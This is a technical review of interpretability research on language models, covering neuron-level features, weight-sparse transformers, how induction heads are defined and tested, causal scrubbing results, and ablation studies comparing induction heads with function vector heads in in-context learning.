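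Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the underlying layer. The Jacobian results support this, but a Jacobian covers only small changes to the input. The comparison between runs supports it less well as dictionaries grow, since just over half of the stable features in the largest dictionary matched no neuron. Neuron features' share of activations also depends on how researchers train the transcoder, and it was only 13% to 25% in the runs shown in the table.

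### Networks trained to have simple neurons

Another approach is to train a network whose neurons are easier to interpret. Bricken and colleagues had tried this by allowing very few neurons to be active at once, but gave up. They explain the failure using an example with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, each of which determines the next token. If the neuron is active in only one context, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it is active in two, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training to reduce the loss therefore favors a neuron that is active in two contexts, even without superposition.

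In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) restricted the weights instead. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons. On 20 simple tasks in Python code, the circuits that performed the tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

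In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first layer responds to either kind of mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the position where the string should end. The researchers could draw the whole circuit, which has nine connections. Ablating everything outside a circuit preserved the model's performance on that circuit's task, while ablating the circuit itself ruined the performance.

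Even in these sparse models, Gao and colleagues found that only some of the units were exactly monosemantic over the full training data. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other roles. These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and their neurons are simple because of how the researchers trained them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the result to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights have an understandable role, but that this did not hold for ordinary models. The sparse models show that a language model can have simple neurons, but they provide little evidence about whether ordinary models do.

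### Useful units with more than one meaning

The 2026 results make the neuron a useful unit of causal analysis again. In an ordinary language model, a researcher can find a fairly small set of neurons that produces a behaviour, change their activations and predict what happens. This doesn't require each neuron to stand for one concept. The score that Arora and colleagues used measures how much a neuron affects one output on particular inputs, but not what the neuron does elsewhere.

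In their own Dallas circuit, one of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group has a description mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as responding to words ending in "un". Both neurons may help the model produce "Austin", but neither is a detector for the concept its group is named after.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also report concepts that no single neuron picks out. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer are active, none of them specific to red. Learned features that combine two to four neurons pick out the colour more cleanly. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they also checked whether the text that most strongly activated the best-matching transcoder feature or neuron contained the phrase. It did 76% of the time for features and almost never for neurons. They are unsure whether the model itself represents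 such phrases as units.

A neuron that closely matches a learned feature isn't necessarily monosemantic. In the same layer of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were typically active only about a third as often as the neurons they matched. The feature captures only some of the contexts that activate the neuron, and the rest may include the neuron's other meanings.

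## Induction heads, one name for a mechanism and a behaviour

Researchers use the name "induction head" in two ways. Some mean an attention head that works by a particular mechanism, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found in 2021 by examining the weights of a very small transformer. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues used the name in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) for any head that does well on a behavioural test, so they could look for such heads in models too large to examine that way. A head can pass the test even if nobody knows how it works or what else it does, so a finding about one kind of induction head may not hold for the other.

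### How the mechanism completes "Dursley"

The small transformer had two layers of attention heads and no feedforward layers. Suppose such a model has read "Mr Dursley" earlier in a text and has now reached "Mrs Durs". The tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley", so the model has just read "urs" for the second time and should predict "ley".

Two heads produce this prediction together. One is a previous-token head in the first layer, which attends from each position to the one just before it. At "ley", it copies information about "urs" into the residual stream, which then contains information about both the current token and the one before it.

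The induction head is in the second layer. At the second "urs", it computes its query from the token "urs". It computes its key at each earlier position from what the previous-token head wrote there. At "ley", the previous-token head recorded the preceding token, "urs", so the key matches the query. The induction head therefore attends to "ley" and copies it by raising its score as the next token.

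The attention weight from position i to position j is

a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j) / Σ_l exp(q_i · k_l)

where l runs over every position up to and including i. The query is q_i = x_i · W_Q and the key is k_j = x_j · W_K, where x is the content of the residual stream. If the dot product is 5 for "ley" and 0 for 40 other positions, "ley" gets 148/(148 + 40), or 79% of the attention. If the dot product is 8, "ley" gets 99%.

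In this mechanism, the query depends on the token at position i and the key depends on the token at position j − 1. The dot product of the query and key is large when the two tokens are the same, whichever token that is, so the head can complete a name that never appeared in the training data.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues checked this in the weights. They multiplied the matrices on the path from the tokens to the attention scores to get a matrix with a number for every pair of tokens. If the head matches each token with itself, the eigenvalues of this matrix should be mostly positive. If the head copies, the same should hold for the matrix that connects the attended token to the predicted one. All the induction heads in their model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both matrices. The researchers had picked these heads because the heads seemed to read from the previous-token head, which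 didn't guarantee that they would match identical tokens.

A one-layer transformer can't do this, because no earlier head has written "urs" onto the position of "ley". The next token should be B after the sequence A B C A and C after A C B A. In a one-layer model, a head at the final A computes its keys and values from single tokens, and both sequences contain the same tokens, so its output is the same for both unless it uses the tokens' positions. Positions help only if the repetition always comes at the same distance.

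The two-head mechanism is the simplest of several. If an earlier head attends further back, the induction head can match "D" and "urs" together rather than "urs" alone. Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in GPT-2 of a different mechanism, which they call pointer arithmetic. In this mechanism, an earlier head at the second "urs" attends to the first "urs" and copies its position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. The earlier head's output goes into the query instead of the key, but the model still predicts "ley".

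### A test on repeated random tokens

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues admitted that in their earlier work "we were a bit vague on the exact definition of induction heads". They had found behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and had called any head in this cluster an induction head. They now defined induction heads by two properties that can be measured by running the model, because weights are much harder to analyse in large models with feedforward layers.

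The test uses a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head shows prefix matching if it attends to the token that followed the current token at its previous occurrence. It shows copying if its output raises the score of the token it attends to. The tokens are random so that a head can't succeed by attending to tokens that would plausibly come next in ordinary text.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the prefix-matching score. For a sequence of n tokens that appears twice, it is

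(1/n) Σ a_i,(i−n+1)

where i runs over the second copy, from n + 1 to 2n. Take the sequence "cup seven moss cup seven moss", so that n is 3. At the second "cup", in position 4, the head should attend to position 2, which contains "seven". At positions 5 and 6, it should attend to positions 3 and 4. If the three attention weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

Olsson and colleagues calculated the copying score from the head's direct effect on the score of each token in a random sequence. They ignored the tokens whose scores the head lowered and measured how much of the total increase went to the token it was attending to. The copying score runs from −1, if the head raises only other tokens' scores, to 1, if it raises only the attended token's score.

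In small models without feedforward layers, both scores correlated well with the weight-based measures, so the two definitions pick out much the same heads there. Nobody could make this check in the larger models. Olsson and colleagues also found that heads have these properties to different degrees, so researchers have to choose a threshold to count induction heads.

Later researchers have applied the test in different ways. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the prefix-matching score is enough, because nearly all heads copy to some extent and the copying score separates them less clearly. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) accepts that an induction head should have both properties, but selects heads by prefix matching alone. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counts a head as an induction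 head if its average attention to the correct token is above 0.3.

Leaving out the copying test greatly increases the number of heads that qualify. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) required heads to be in the top 5% for both prefix matching and copying, and only seven of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were. About 51 would have qualified on prefix matching alone. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would pass both tests by chance, so the scores are related in this model, but only weakly, at least at this threshold.

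Copying also mattered in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces the training examples that strengthen an induction head. The method worked better with a measure that covered the whole head than with a measure of prefix matching alone.

### Heads that pass the test and do something else

Variengien, in *Some common confusion about induction heads*, argues that people often switch from one definition to the other. They introduce induction heads as a circuit of two heads, then call them important because they may account for most in-context learning. But Olsson and colleagues made that claim about heads that pass the behavioural test. Readers may then wrongly believe that researchers have worked out how induction heads operate in large language models.

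According to Variengien, every mechanistic induction head is also a behavioural one, but a behavioural one may not be mechanistic. Random tokens have no grammar, topic or meaning, so repetition is almost the only thing that helps to predict them. A head that does something complicated with ordinary text may fall back on repeating the sequence when the tokens are random.

Olsson and colleagues had themselves reported heads that do more than repeat. One, in a model with 13 billion parameters, helps with translation. They gave the model the sentence "This is the largest temple that I've ever seen" in English, followed by French and German versions. As the model went through a translation, the head attended to the word in an earlier version whose translation should come next, jumping back or ahead where the word order differed. This head scored 0.85 for prefix matching but only 0.20 for copying,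 while a head that mostly copied text literally scored 0.75 and 0.89. Olsson and colleagues counted both as induction heads, although nobody could have predicted the translation from the test on random tokens.

Variengien's other example is a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Some heads, which the circuit's discoverers called induction heads, help detect that "John" has appeared before. Other heads pass this information to "name movers", which copy "Mary" rather than "John" to the end of the sentence.

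Two of the induction heads and two of the name movers are in the model's top 10% for both prefix matching and copying, so all four are behavioural induction heads. But a name mover that attends from "to" back to "Mary" isn't doing induction, because "Mary" did not follow an earlier "to". The induction heads do respond to a repetition, but in this circuit their output matters because other heads use it. The copying score misses this use because it measures only a head's direct effect on the next token.

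The test can also miss heads. In a comment on the same post, Variengien described an experiment replacing the distant text in a head's input with unrelated text, using the smallest version of GPT-2. For some heads with low induction scores, the replacement raised the model's loss, which showed that these heads depend on distant text. They may do a form of induction that works only on natural language, or they may do something else.

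### Testing the simple mechanism

The two-head mechanism is an incomplete explanation even in two-layer models. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis, then at Redwood Research, tested where the heads attend. He measured how much the loss rose when he ablated each head, and how much of that rise he could avoid by giving the head an idealised attention pattern instead.

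Making the previous-token head attend exactly to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss. For the induction head, Scherlis used a pattern that attended only to the first token of the text and to exact matches of the current token. This recovered about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%.

Researchers at Redwood then used causal scrubbing to test where the induction heads get their information. In this method, researchers state a hypothesis about which inputs matter to each part of the network, then replace every other input to that part with its value on an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, these replacements shouldn't affect the loss.

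They applied this to two induction heads in a model with two layers of eight heads. They measured the loss only after tokens for which repetition is a useful guide. With the network intact, the loss was 0.160. When they replaced the entire output of the induction heads with their output on unrelated text, it rose to 0.213. If L is the loss under a hypothesis, the share of the loss recovered is

(0.213 − L) / 0.053

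Under the simple mechanism, the induction head's query should depend only on the current token, its key only on what the previous-token head copied from the position before, and its value only on the attended token. The researchers tested each of these claims separately and then all three together.

| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
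| Only what the simple mechanism requires | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average behaviour of the other first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the exact behaviour of four first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Simplified versions of three of those heads instead | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The simple mechanism recovered only 35%, leaving the loss at about 0.194. The Redwood researchers asked some of the people who had proposed the mechanism to guess the number, and their guesses were roughly right.

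A recovery of 35% doesn't mean 35% of the explanation is correct, because the replacements put information from an unrelated text into the network, which can push the head towards a wrong output. Variengien was unsure whether the simple mechanism is mostly right but missing details, or is only a small part of what happens, but thought it was probably the best short description available.

Every first-layer head changes the residual stream. Most attend partly to the current token, and an induction head can learn to rely on their typical effect. In the first refinement, the researchers therefore let these heads contribute but took their attention weights from the unrelated text, so that only their usual pattern could help. This raised the total to 62%. Letting the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%, because the induction heads could then match "D" and "urs" together.

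The remaining problem was that some first-layer heads attend to every copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for instance, one of them attended to all the earlier occurrences of "Democratic". Averaging over many texts hides this pattern because the copies are in different places each time. When the researchers left three such heads and the previous-token head completely unaltered, the total rose to 91%.

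They were still dissatisfied with this version, because leaving a head unaltered does not explain what the head does. A hypothesis that left the whole network unaltered would recover 100% without explaining anything. For the last row of the table, they used the fact that a first-layer head reads only single tokens, so attending to another copy of "Democratic" gives it the same information as attending to the current one. They therefore treated the three heads as if they always attended to the current token, and replaced any difference between the heads' actual behaviour and this simplified behaviour with the corresponding difference from the unrelated text.

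This version recovered 86%. It is a better explanation than the one that recovered 91%, because it makes a specific claim about the three heads that the test could have refuted. A further version added rules for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a" or "an", and reached 89%.

### A refined function or several functions

Critics of the original work took these results as evidence that induction heads do much besides induction. Chris Olah, who helped discover induction heads, disagreed in an online discussion with a researcher who had cited the results. Olah argued that the experiments mostly give a more precise account of one function and don't show that the heads have unrelated ones, much as a supposed golden retriever detector may turn out to respond to floppy ears.

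Olah also said that richer matching was not surprising. The 2021 paper had called the two-head mechanism the minimal way to make an induction head and mentioned heads that match more than one preceding token. It had also described induction heads as a kind of copying head, so some general copying was to be expected.

Olah did concede one mistake about the heads in the 2021 model, caused by a software bug. The team wanted to measure how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes. To save time, their software rearranged the matrices in a way that is valid for eigenvalues but not for the quantity they wanted. The corrected figures still showed that the previous-token head was important, but also that two of the induction heads read from another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The original heads were therefore more complicated than the paper had reported,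 in much the way that Redwood's refinements suggest.

The other researcher accepted the main point, writing that the scrubbing results probably "aren't actually about the question we were talking about". The design of the experiment supports this, because it measured the loss only where induction was likely to help. It therefore tested how the heads do induction, and couldn't reveal what they do elsewhere or show that induction is all they do. Olah believed that most induction heads mainly do induction, based on an informal look at their behaviour on many random examples of text, but allowed that they might also have minor functions.

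Olah's reply is convincing about causal scrubbing, but it doesn't answer Variengien's argument about the behavioural test. The name movers in GPT-2 pass that test and also do something that isn't induction on the current token. A broader description such as "copies a relevant earlier token" would cover both activities, but it would also fit a great many other heads.

### Induction on features

Translation is an example of fuzzy induction, in which a head matches things that are similar rather than identical. Literal induction completes A B … A with B, while fuzzy induction completes A* B* … A with B, where A* resembles A and B* resembles B. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the same mechanism could do both if it compared properties more abstract than token identity. They had not been able to trace this in the weights of a large model.

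Another suggestive example comes from a model given lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3". The number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. One head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type as the current one, compared with about 25% if its attention had been spread evenly over the earlier lines. It often ignored lines that shared a word with the current line but belonged to another type.

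Luger and colleagues examined how a fuzzy head does this in Claude Haiku 3.5. In a rhyming poem, the head attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. They split the attention score into contributions from pairs of learned features, one at each position. In the strongest pair, the feature at "gleam" represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the one at the line break represented a line break after an "ee" sound.

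This has the same form as the Dursley example, except that the head matches a sound instead of a token. A line break has no sound of its own, so some earlier head must have brought that information to it, as the previous-token head does with "urs". Although the matching is fuzzy, the head copies the line break literally, making the model more likely to start a new line.

The result is good evidence that literal and fuzzy induction can be one function at different levels of abstraction. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, opposites, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", and the first items of two lists. They found literal copying mostly in early layers and fuzzier matching in the middle ones. The usual induction score counts only matches between identical tokens, so it doesn't detect fuzzy matching.

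Literal copying isn't enough for translation, because the head attends to a word in one language and the model must produce a word in another. Olsson and colleagues suspected that later layers complete the translation, which would help explain the translation head's low copying score. Scherlis found that copying was somewhat fuzzy even in the heads of two-layer models, which promoted tokens similar in meaning to the attended one. The division between fuzzy matching and literal copying may therefore not hold for every induction head.

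### Choosing between earlier occurrences

The simple mechanism doesn't specify how to choose between several earlier occurrences of the current token. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model. They repeated a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times and looked at where the induction heads in one layer attended. One head attended most to the latest repetition and another to the earliest. A third attended about equally to all of them, and a fourth did the same but also attended to neighbouring tokens.

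When they scrambled the words of the third repetition, the two heads that had spread their attention almost stopped attending to that repetition. In a further test, they made three scrambled versions of the phrase and presented each three times in mixed order. Every version contained the same tokens, so a head that matched only the current token would have attended to all of them equally. Most of the heads attended more to earlier copies of the current version, though one did so only after the first three presentations.

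Saanum and Schulz take this delay as a sign that the head adapts to the text, perhaps by using its prediction errors. A simpler explanation, that the head matches two or three tokens in a row, fits much of the evidence. Such a head will attend to the right version of a phrase and not to a scrambled one, because the preceding tokens differ. Early in the sequence, there may also be no earlier copy of the current version to attend to. The study covers a few heads in one model, but it shows that heads with the same name can make different predictions from the same text.

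Longer matches don't explain every choice. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) compares heads that retrieve tokens from distant parts of novels with a rule that chooses the occurrence whose preceding tokens best match the current ones. In about a tenth of cases, the heads disagreed with the rule and were correct. In most of those cases, the occurrence the heads chose shared no preceding token with the current position, and it usually wasn't the most recent one. The heads seem to also use the content of the surrounding text. However, cases of disagreement are bound to have little overlap, and the paper didn't measure how common such occurrences are in general.

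### How training builds the mechanism

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a setting where a model needs only the simple mechanism. The model receives a series of items, each followed by a label, and then one of the items again, and has to produce that item's label. This is the same problem as predicting "ley" after the second "urs". The model has two layers with one attention head each.

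For a simplified version of this model, they proved that training changes the weights in only 19 independent ways, however many weights there are. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that each training step uses the whole distribution of data, and that the data have no preferred directions. In their experiments, only three of the 19 changes became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, as a previous-token head does. Another makes the repeated item attend to the label that carries matching information. The third turns the retrieved label into the model's output. When the researchers fixed the other 16 at zero, the mechanism formed slightly faster.

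The model learns the three steps in the reverse of the order it uses them. Before training, each head spreads its attention evenly, so the model retrieves an average of everything in the context. The correct label is a small part of that average, and the model can lower its loss a little by passing it to the output. Once it does, attending to the right label in the second layer lowers the loss further, and the second layer can do this using the little information about each item that the first layer already carries to the label. Last, the first layer learns to attend to the preceding item, which happens quickly because the rest of the mechanism is already in place.

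This also explains why longer contexts slow the process. With N pairs, the correct label makes up a share of the average proportional to 1/N, so the output step takes time proportional to N. The matching step depends on a second signal that is also diluted by N, so it takes time proportional to N². When N is large, doubling the number of pairs therefore makes the whole mechanism take about four times as long to form. For this calculation, Muşat and colleagues also assumed that only the three important quantities can change and that the question is always about the last pair.

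They count an induction head as present only when all three quantities exceed a fixed value, so their results concern the mechanism rather than the behavioural test. Ordinary text contains much more information that a head can use than pairs of unrelated items do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in models with more layers and with feedforward layers, and Redwood found extra sources of information in its experiments even in a two-layer model trained on ordinary text.

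## Whether induction heads produce in-context learning

The idea that induction heads might be the mechanism for most in-context learning in large transformers comes from Olsson and colleagues, who called their evidence "preliminary and indirect" and their case circumstantial. They defined induction heads by their behaviour. Later experiments seemed to conflict, mostly because researchers use "in-context learning" for two different abilities.

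### Few-shot learning and the token-loss difference

Few-shot in-context learning means doing a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model should answer "Cairo". Researchers measure it by the model's accuracy on a set of such tasks.

The other ability is a general improvement in prediction as a text gets longer. Olsson and colleagues measured it with the token-loss difference, which is the average loss on the 50th token of a text minus the average loss on the 500th. The choice of positions was somewhat arbitrary, but other positions led to the same conclusions. Olsson and colleagues preferred this measure because it doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but admitted that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours.

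A model can improve on one measure but not the other. In a novel about the Dursleys, a model that copies repeated names will predict many later tokens better, which raises the token-loss difference. But copying doesn't help it answer "Cairo", because the word isn't in the prompt. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues call such tasks abstractive in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). In an extractive task, such as picking the first word of a list, the answer is in the prompt.

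One of Olsson and colleagues' results suggests that the token-loss difference and few-shot performance measure different things. After early training, the token-loss difference was about the same in a tiny two-layer model as in one with 13 billion parameters, although few-shot ability improves greatly with size. The large models predicted better at every position, but they gained most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels out any advantage already present at the 50th token.

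### Six arguments for the hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers during training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. They made six arguments and graded the strength of each.

The first argument that induction heads produce in-context learning is that the two appear at the same time in training. In every model with more than one layer, the token-loss difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 while the model was training on roughly its third to fifth billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Heads with high prefix-matching scores formed in the same period. In one-layer models, no such heads formed and the token-loss difference stayed small.

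The predictions that changed most in this period involved repeated text. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the model became better at completing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. Induction heads should produce both changes.

A common cause could also explain the timing. Perhaps the models were learning to combine heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. For the large models, Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 snapshots of training, so they couldn't time the changes precisely.

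The next argument comes from changing the architecture. To give even one-layer models the information about the preceding token that induction needs, Olsson and colleagues let each head mix every key with the one before it:

new k_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_(j−1)

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also tested models with smeared keys, which mix each token's key with the preceding token's key in a proportion learned for each head. With this change, one-layer models developed the large difference in loss between early and late tokens that they had lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than timing alone, because the researchers altered the architecture and observed the effect. But smeared keys would help any mechanism that needs to know the preceding token, and in large models other mechanisms may add to the effect.

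Ablation provides the strongest evidence. In small models without feedforward layers, nearly all of the token-loss difference came from induction heads. Ablation results are harder to interpret in models with feedforward layers, where a head may contribute through its effect on a later layer. When two heads do similar things, ablating one at a time can also understate the importance of both. Olsson and colleagues didn't ablate heads in their large models, where the computation needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model.

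The remaining arguments are more indirect. Some induction heads in a large model also translate or match abstract patterns, so they might account for more than literal copying. The known mechanism should also improve prediction as a text gets longer, because a longer text contains more earlier cases to copy from. In two-layer models without feedforward layers, the only obvious alternative is a simpler kind of copying head, and one-layer models have those without showing the large improvement. Large and small models look alike on all these measurements, so the simplest assumption is that both use the same mechanism. But Olsson and colleagues noted that large models have the capacity for mechanisms that small ones don't, and that these might form at the same time as induction heads.

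The table gives their grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning.

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with feedforward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appear together in training | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Shift together with smeared keys | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Ablation | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| Examples of abstract behaviour | No grade | No grade | Plausibility only |
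| Known mechanism | Weak | No grade | No grade |
| Similarity of small and large models | No grade | No grade | Analogy only |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes its evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and medium and correlational for large ones. Its first three arguments concern the difference in loss between early and late tokens. Only its examples of translation and pattern matching resemble few-shot tasks, and those show what a few heads do without measuring how much the model depends on them. Even so, many later papers cited it as evidence that induction heads drive few-shot learning.

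### Ablation in few-shot tasks

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested few-shot learning directly. They ranked the heads of Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by prefix matching and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with their averages over ordinary text. In Llama, 1% is about ten heads. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

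In one task, the model had to label a sequence "Foo" if it repeated, as X H X H does, and "Bar" if it did not. Other tasks used other letter patterns, or pairs of words such as a fruit followed by an animal. The table shows Llama's accuracy in per cent after ten examples. Guessing gives about 50%.

| Task | Intact | Top 1% of induction heads ablated | Only their induction attention blocked | Random 1% ablated |
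|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Recursion (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| Centre-embedding (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 74.6 |
| Fruit and animal pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |

The largest drop, on repetition, was about 32 percentage points. InternLM2-20B showed the same pattern with smaller drops of up to 18 points on these tasks. Word pairs were more robust, but ablating 3% of Llama's heads lowered accuracy on them to 69.4%.

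The third column shows results from a more selective experiment, in which Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. This hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads, which is good evidence that the heads' matching itself matters.

The effect extended to ordinary language tasks. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved a model's accuracy over no examples. When Llama judged whether a sentence was subjective, ablating the top 1% of induction heads removed 63.8% of the improvement, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. When classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the model did worse with ten examples than with none.

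These are classification tasks, and the examples contain every label the model might need. The model can match the new item to an earlier one and copy the earlier item's label, which is much easier for an induction head than producing "Cairo". Crosbie and Shutova also noted that their experiments couldn't show whether other mechanisms contribute.

Induction heads also matter for tasks that consist almost entirely of copying. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models could recall a list in order. After one item, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct normally produced the next item on the list with a probability of 0.98. Ablating 50 induction heads reduced this probability to 0.28, while ablating 50 random heads reduced it only to 0.90.

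Even in copying, other parts of the network can matter as much as induction heads. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, set the output of the strongest induction head to zero in several small models. The effect on a copying task was clearly larger than for 24 random heads in three models, but weak or absent in the GPT-2 family. Removing the whole feedforward layer at the same depth often did as much damage or more. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the feedforward layer and by 1.41 without the head. The comparison is uneven because it sets one head against an entire layer, but it shows that an ablation effect alone can't establish that a head is the main mechanism.

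### Function vector heads

In 2024, Todd and colleagues described another kind of head that contributes to few-shot learning, the function vector head, whose output compactly encodes the task shown in the prompt. When researchers add up these outputs for a task such as giving antonyms and insert the sum into the model, the model gives antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples.

To find such heads, researchers first run the model on many correct prompts for a task and average each head's output. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that "Greece" might be followed by "Beijing", which makes the examples useless. Finally, they run the shuffled prompt again with one head's output replaced by its saved average. The head's score is

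score = p(correct answer, head replaced) − p(correct answer, head unchanged)

If replacing the head's output with the saved output raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.10 to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. The saved output is an average over many different questions, so it is very unlikely to contain the answer to this one, but it can supply information about the task, which here is to name the capital.

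Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each head a score for each type and counted the top 2% on each score as heads of that type. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. Function vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

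The two scores are nevertheless related. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function vector score. Ablating the top 10% of induction heads therefore also removes many function vector heads.

### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of each model's heads, replacing their outputs with averages. To keep the comparison fair, they used 26 tasks to identify function vector heads and 19 others to measure few-shot accuracy, with ten examples in each prompt.

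Simply removing the highest-scoring induction heads or function vector heads did more harm than removing random heads, and removing function vector heads did the most. The two effects converged as more heads were removed, as one would expect if the two sets increasingly overlapped.

They then repeated the experiment with exclusion. When ablating induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score, and when ablating function vector heads, they skipped any in the top 2% by induction score. To ablate 10% of Pythia 6.9B's 1,024 heads as induction heads, they would set aside the 20 or so heads with the highest function vector scores, then ablate the 102 remaining heads with the highest induction scores.

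In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads that weren't also strong function vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy little more than ablating random heads did. Ablating function vector heads that weren't also strong induction heads still reduced it a lot. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened as models grew.

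The exclusion covered only the strongest function vector heads, so some of the ablated induction heads probably had moderate function vector scores. That would tend to exaggerate the importance of induction, which makes the small effect of the ablation more convincing. However, the experiment can't measure how much induction and task encoding each contribute in a head that does both, because ablation removes everything the head does. It does show that these models can do without heads that are strong at induction but not at encoding tasks.

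Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier studies, including Crosbie and Shutova's, credited induction heads with effects that came from function vector heads. Crosbie and Shutova didn't control for overlap between the two kinds of heads, but it may not explain all of their results, since they sometimes found large effects after removing only about ten heads. Their tasks probably also relied more on copying labels than Yin and Steinhardt's did. Repeating their experiment while excluding function vector heads from the removal would show how much each explanation contributes.

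### Why the token-loss difference gives another result

When Yin and Steinhardt measured the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, the ranking reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads changed the token-loss difference more than ablating function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. They think their conclusion differed from that of earlier work mainly because of the choice of measure.

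Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same reversal in three models of about 3 billion parameters. They also measured how much ablation raised the loss at each position in the text. Ablating function vector heads raised the loss early on, and the increase then stayed roughly constant. When they ablated induction heads, the increase kept growing as the text went on.

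The token-loss difference measures only how the damage from an ablation changes with position. Suppose ablating function vector heads raises the loss by 0.5 on both the 50th and the 500th token, while ablating induction heads raises it by 0.1 on the 50th and 0.3 on the 500th. Ablating function vector heads then leaves the token-loss difference unchanged, while ablating induction heads lowers it by 0.2, even though ablating function vector heads does more damage at both positions. Something like this happened in Kapl and colleagues' ordinary model, where function vector heads remained more important than induction heads even for late tokens.

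Oddly, in Olsson and colleagues' experiments, ablating most heads other than induction heads increased the token-loss difference. They suggest that some tokens can be predicted either from general knowledge or from the context. If so, damaging the model's general knowledge leaves more for the context to contribute, which increases the token-loss difference even though the model is worse.

Kapl and colleagues also found that a model's reliance on induction heads depends on how researchers build it. They "grew" one model from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers during training, and "looped" another by running eight of its layers twice on each input. When they ablated larger numbers of induction heads, these two models lost more few-shot performance and more of their token-loss difference than the ordinary model did. In all three models, function vector heads still mattered more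 than induction heads for few-shot performance.

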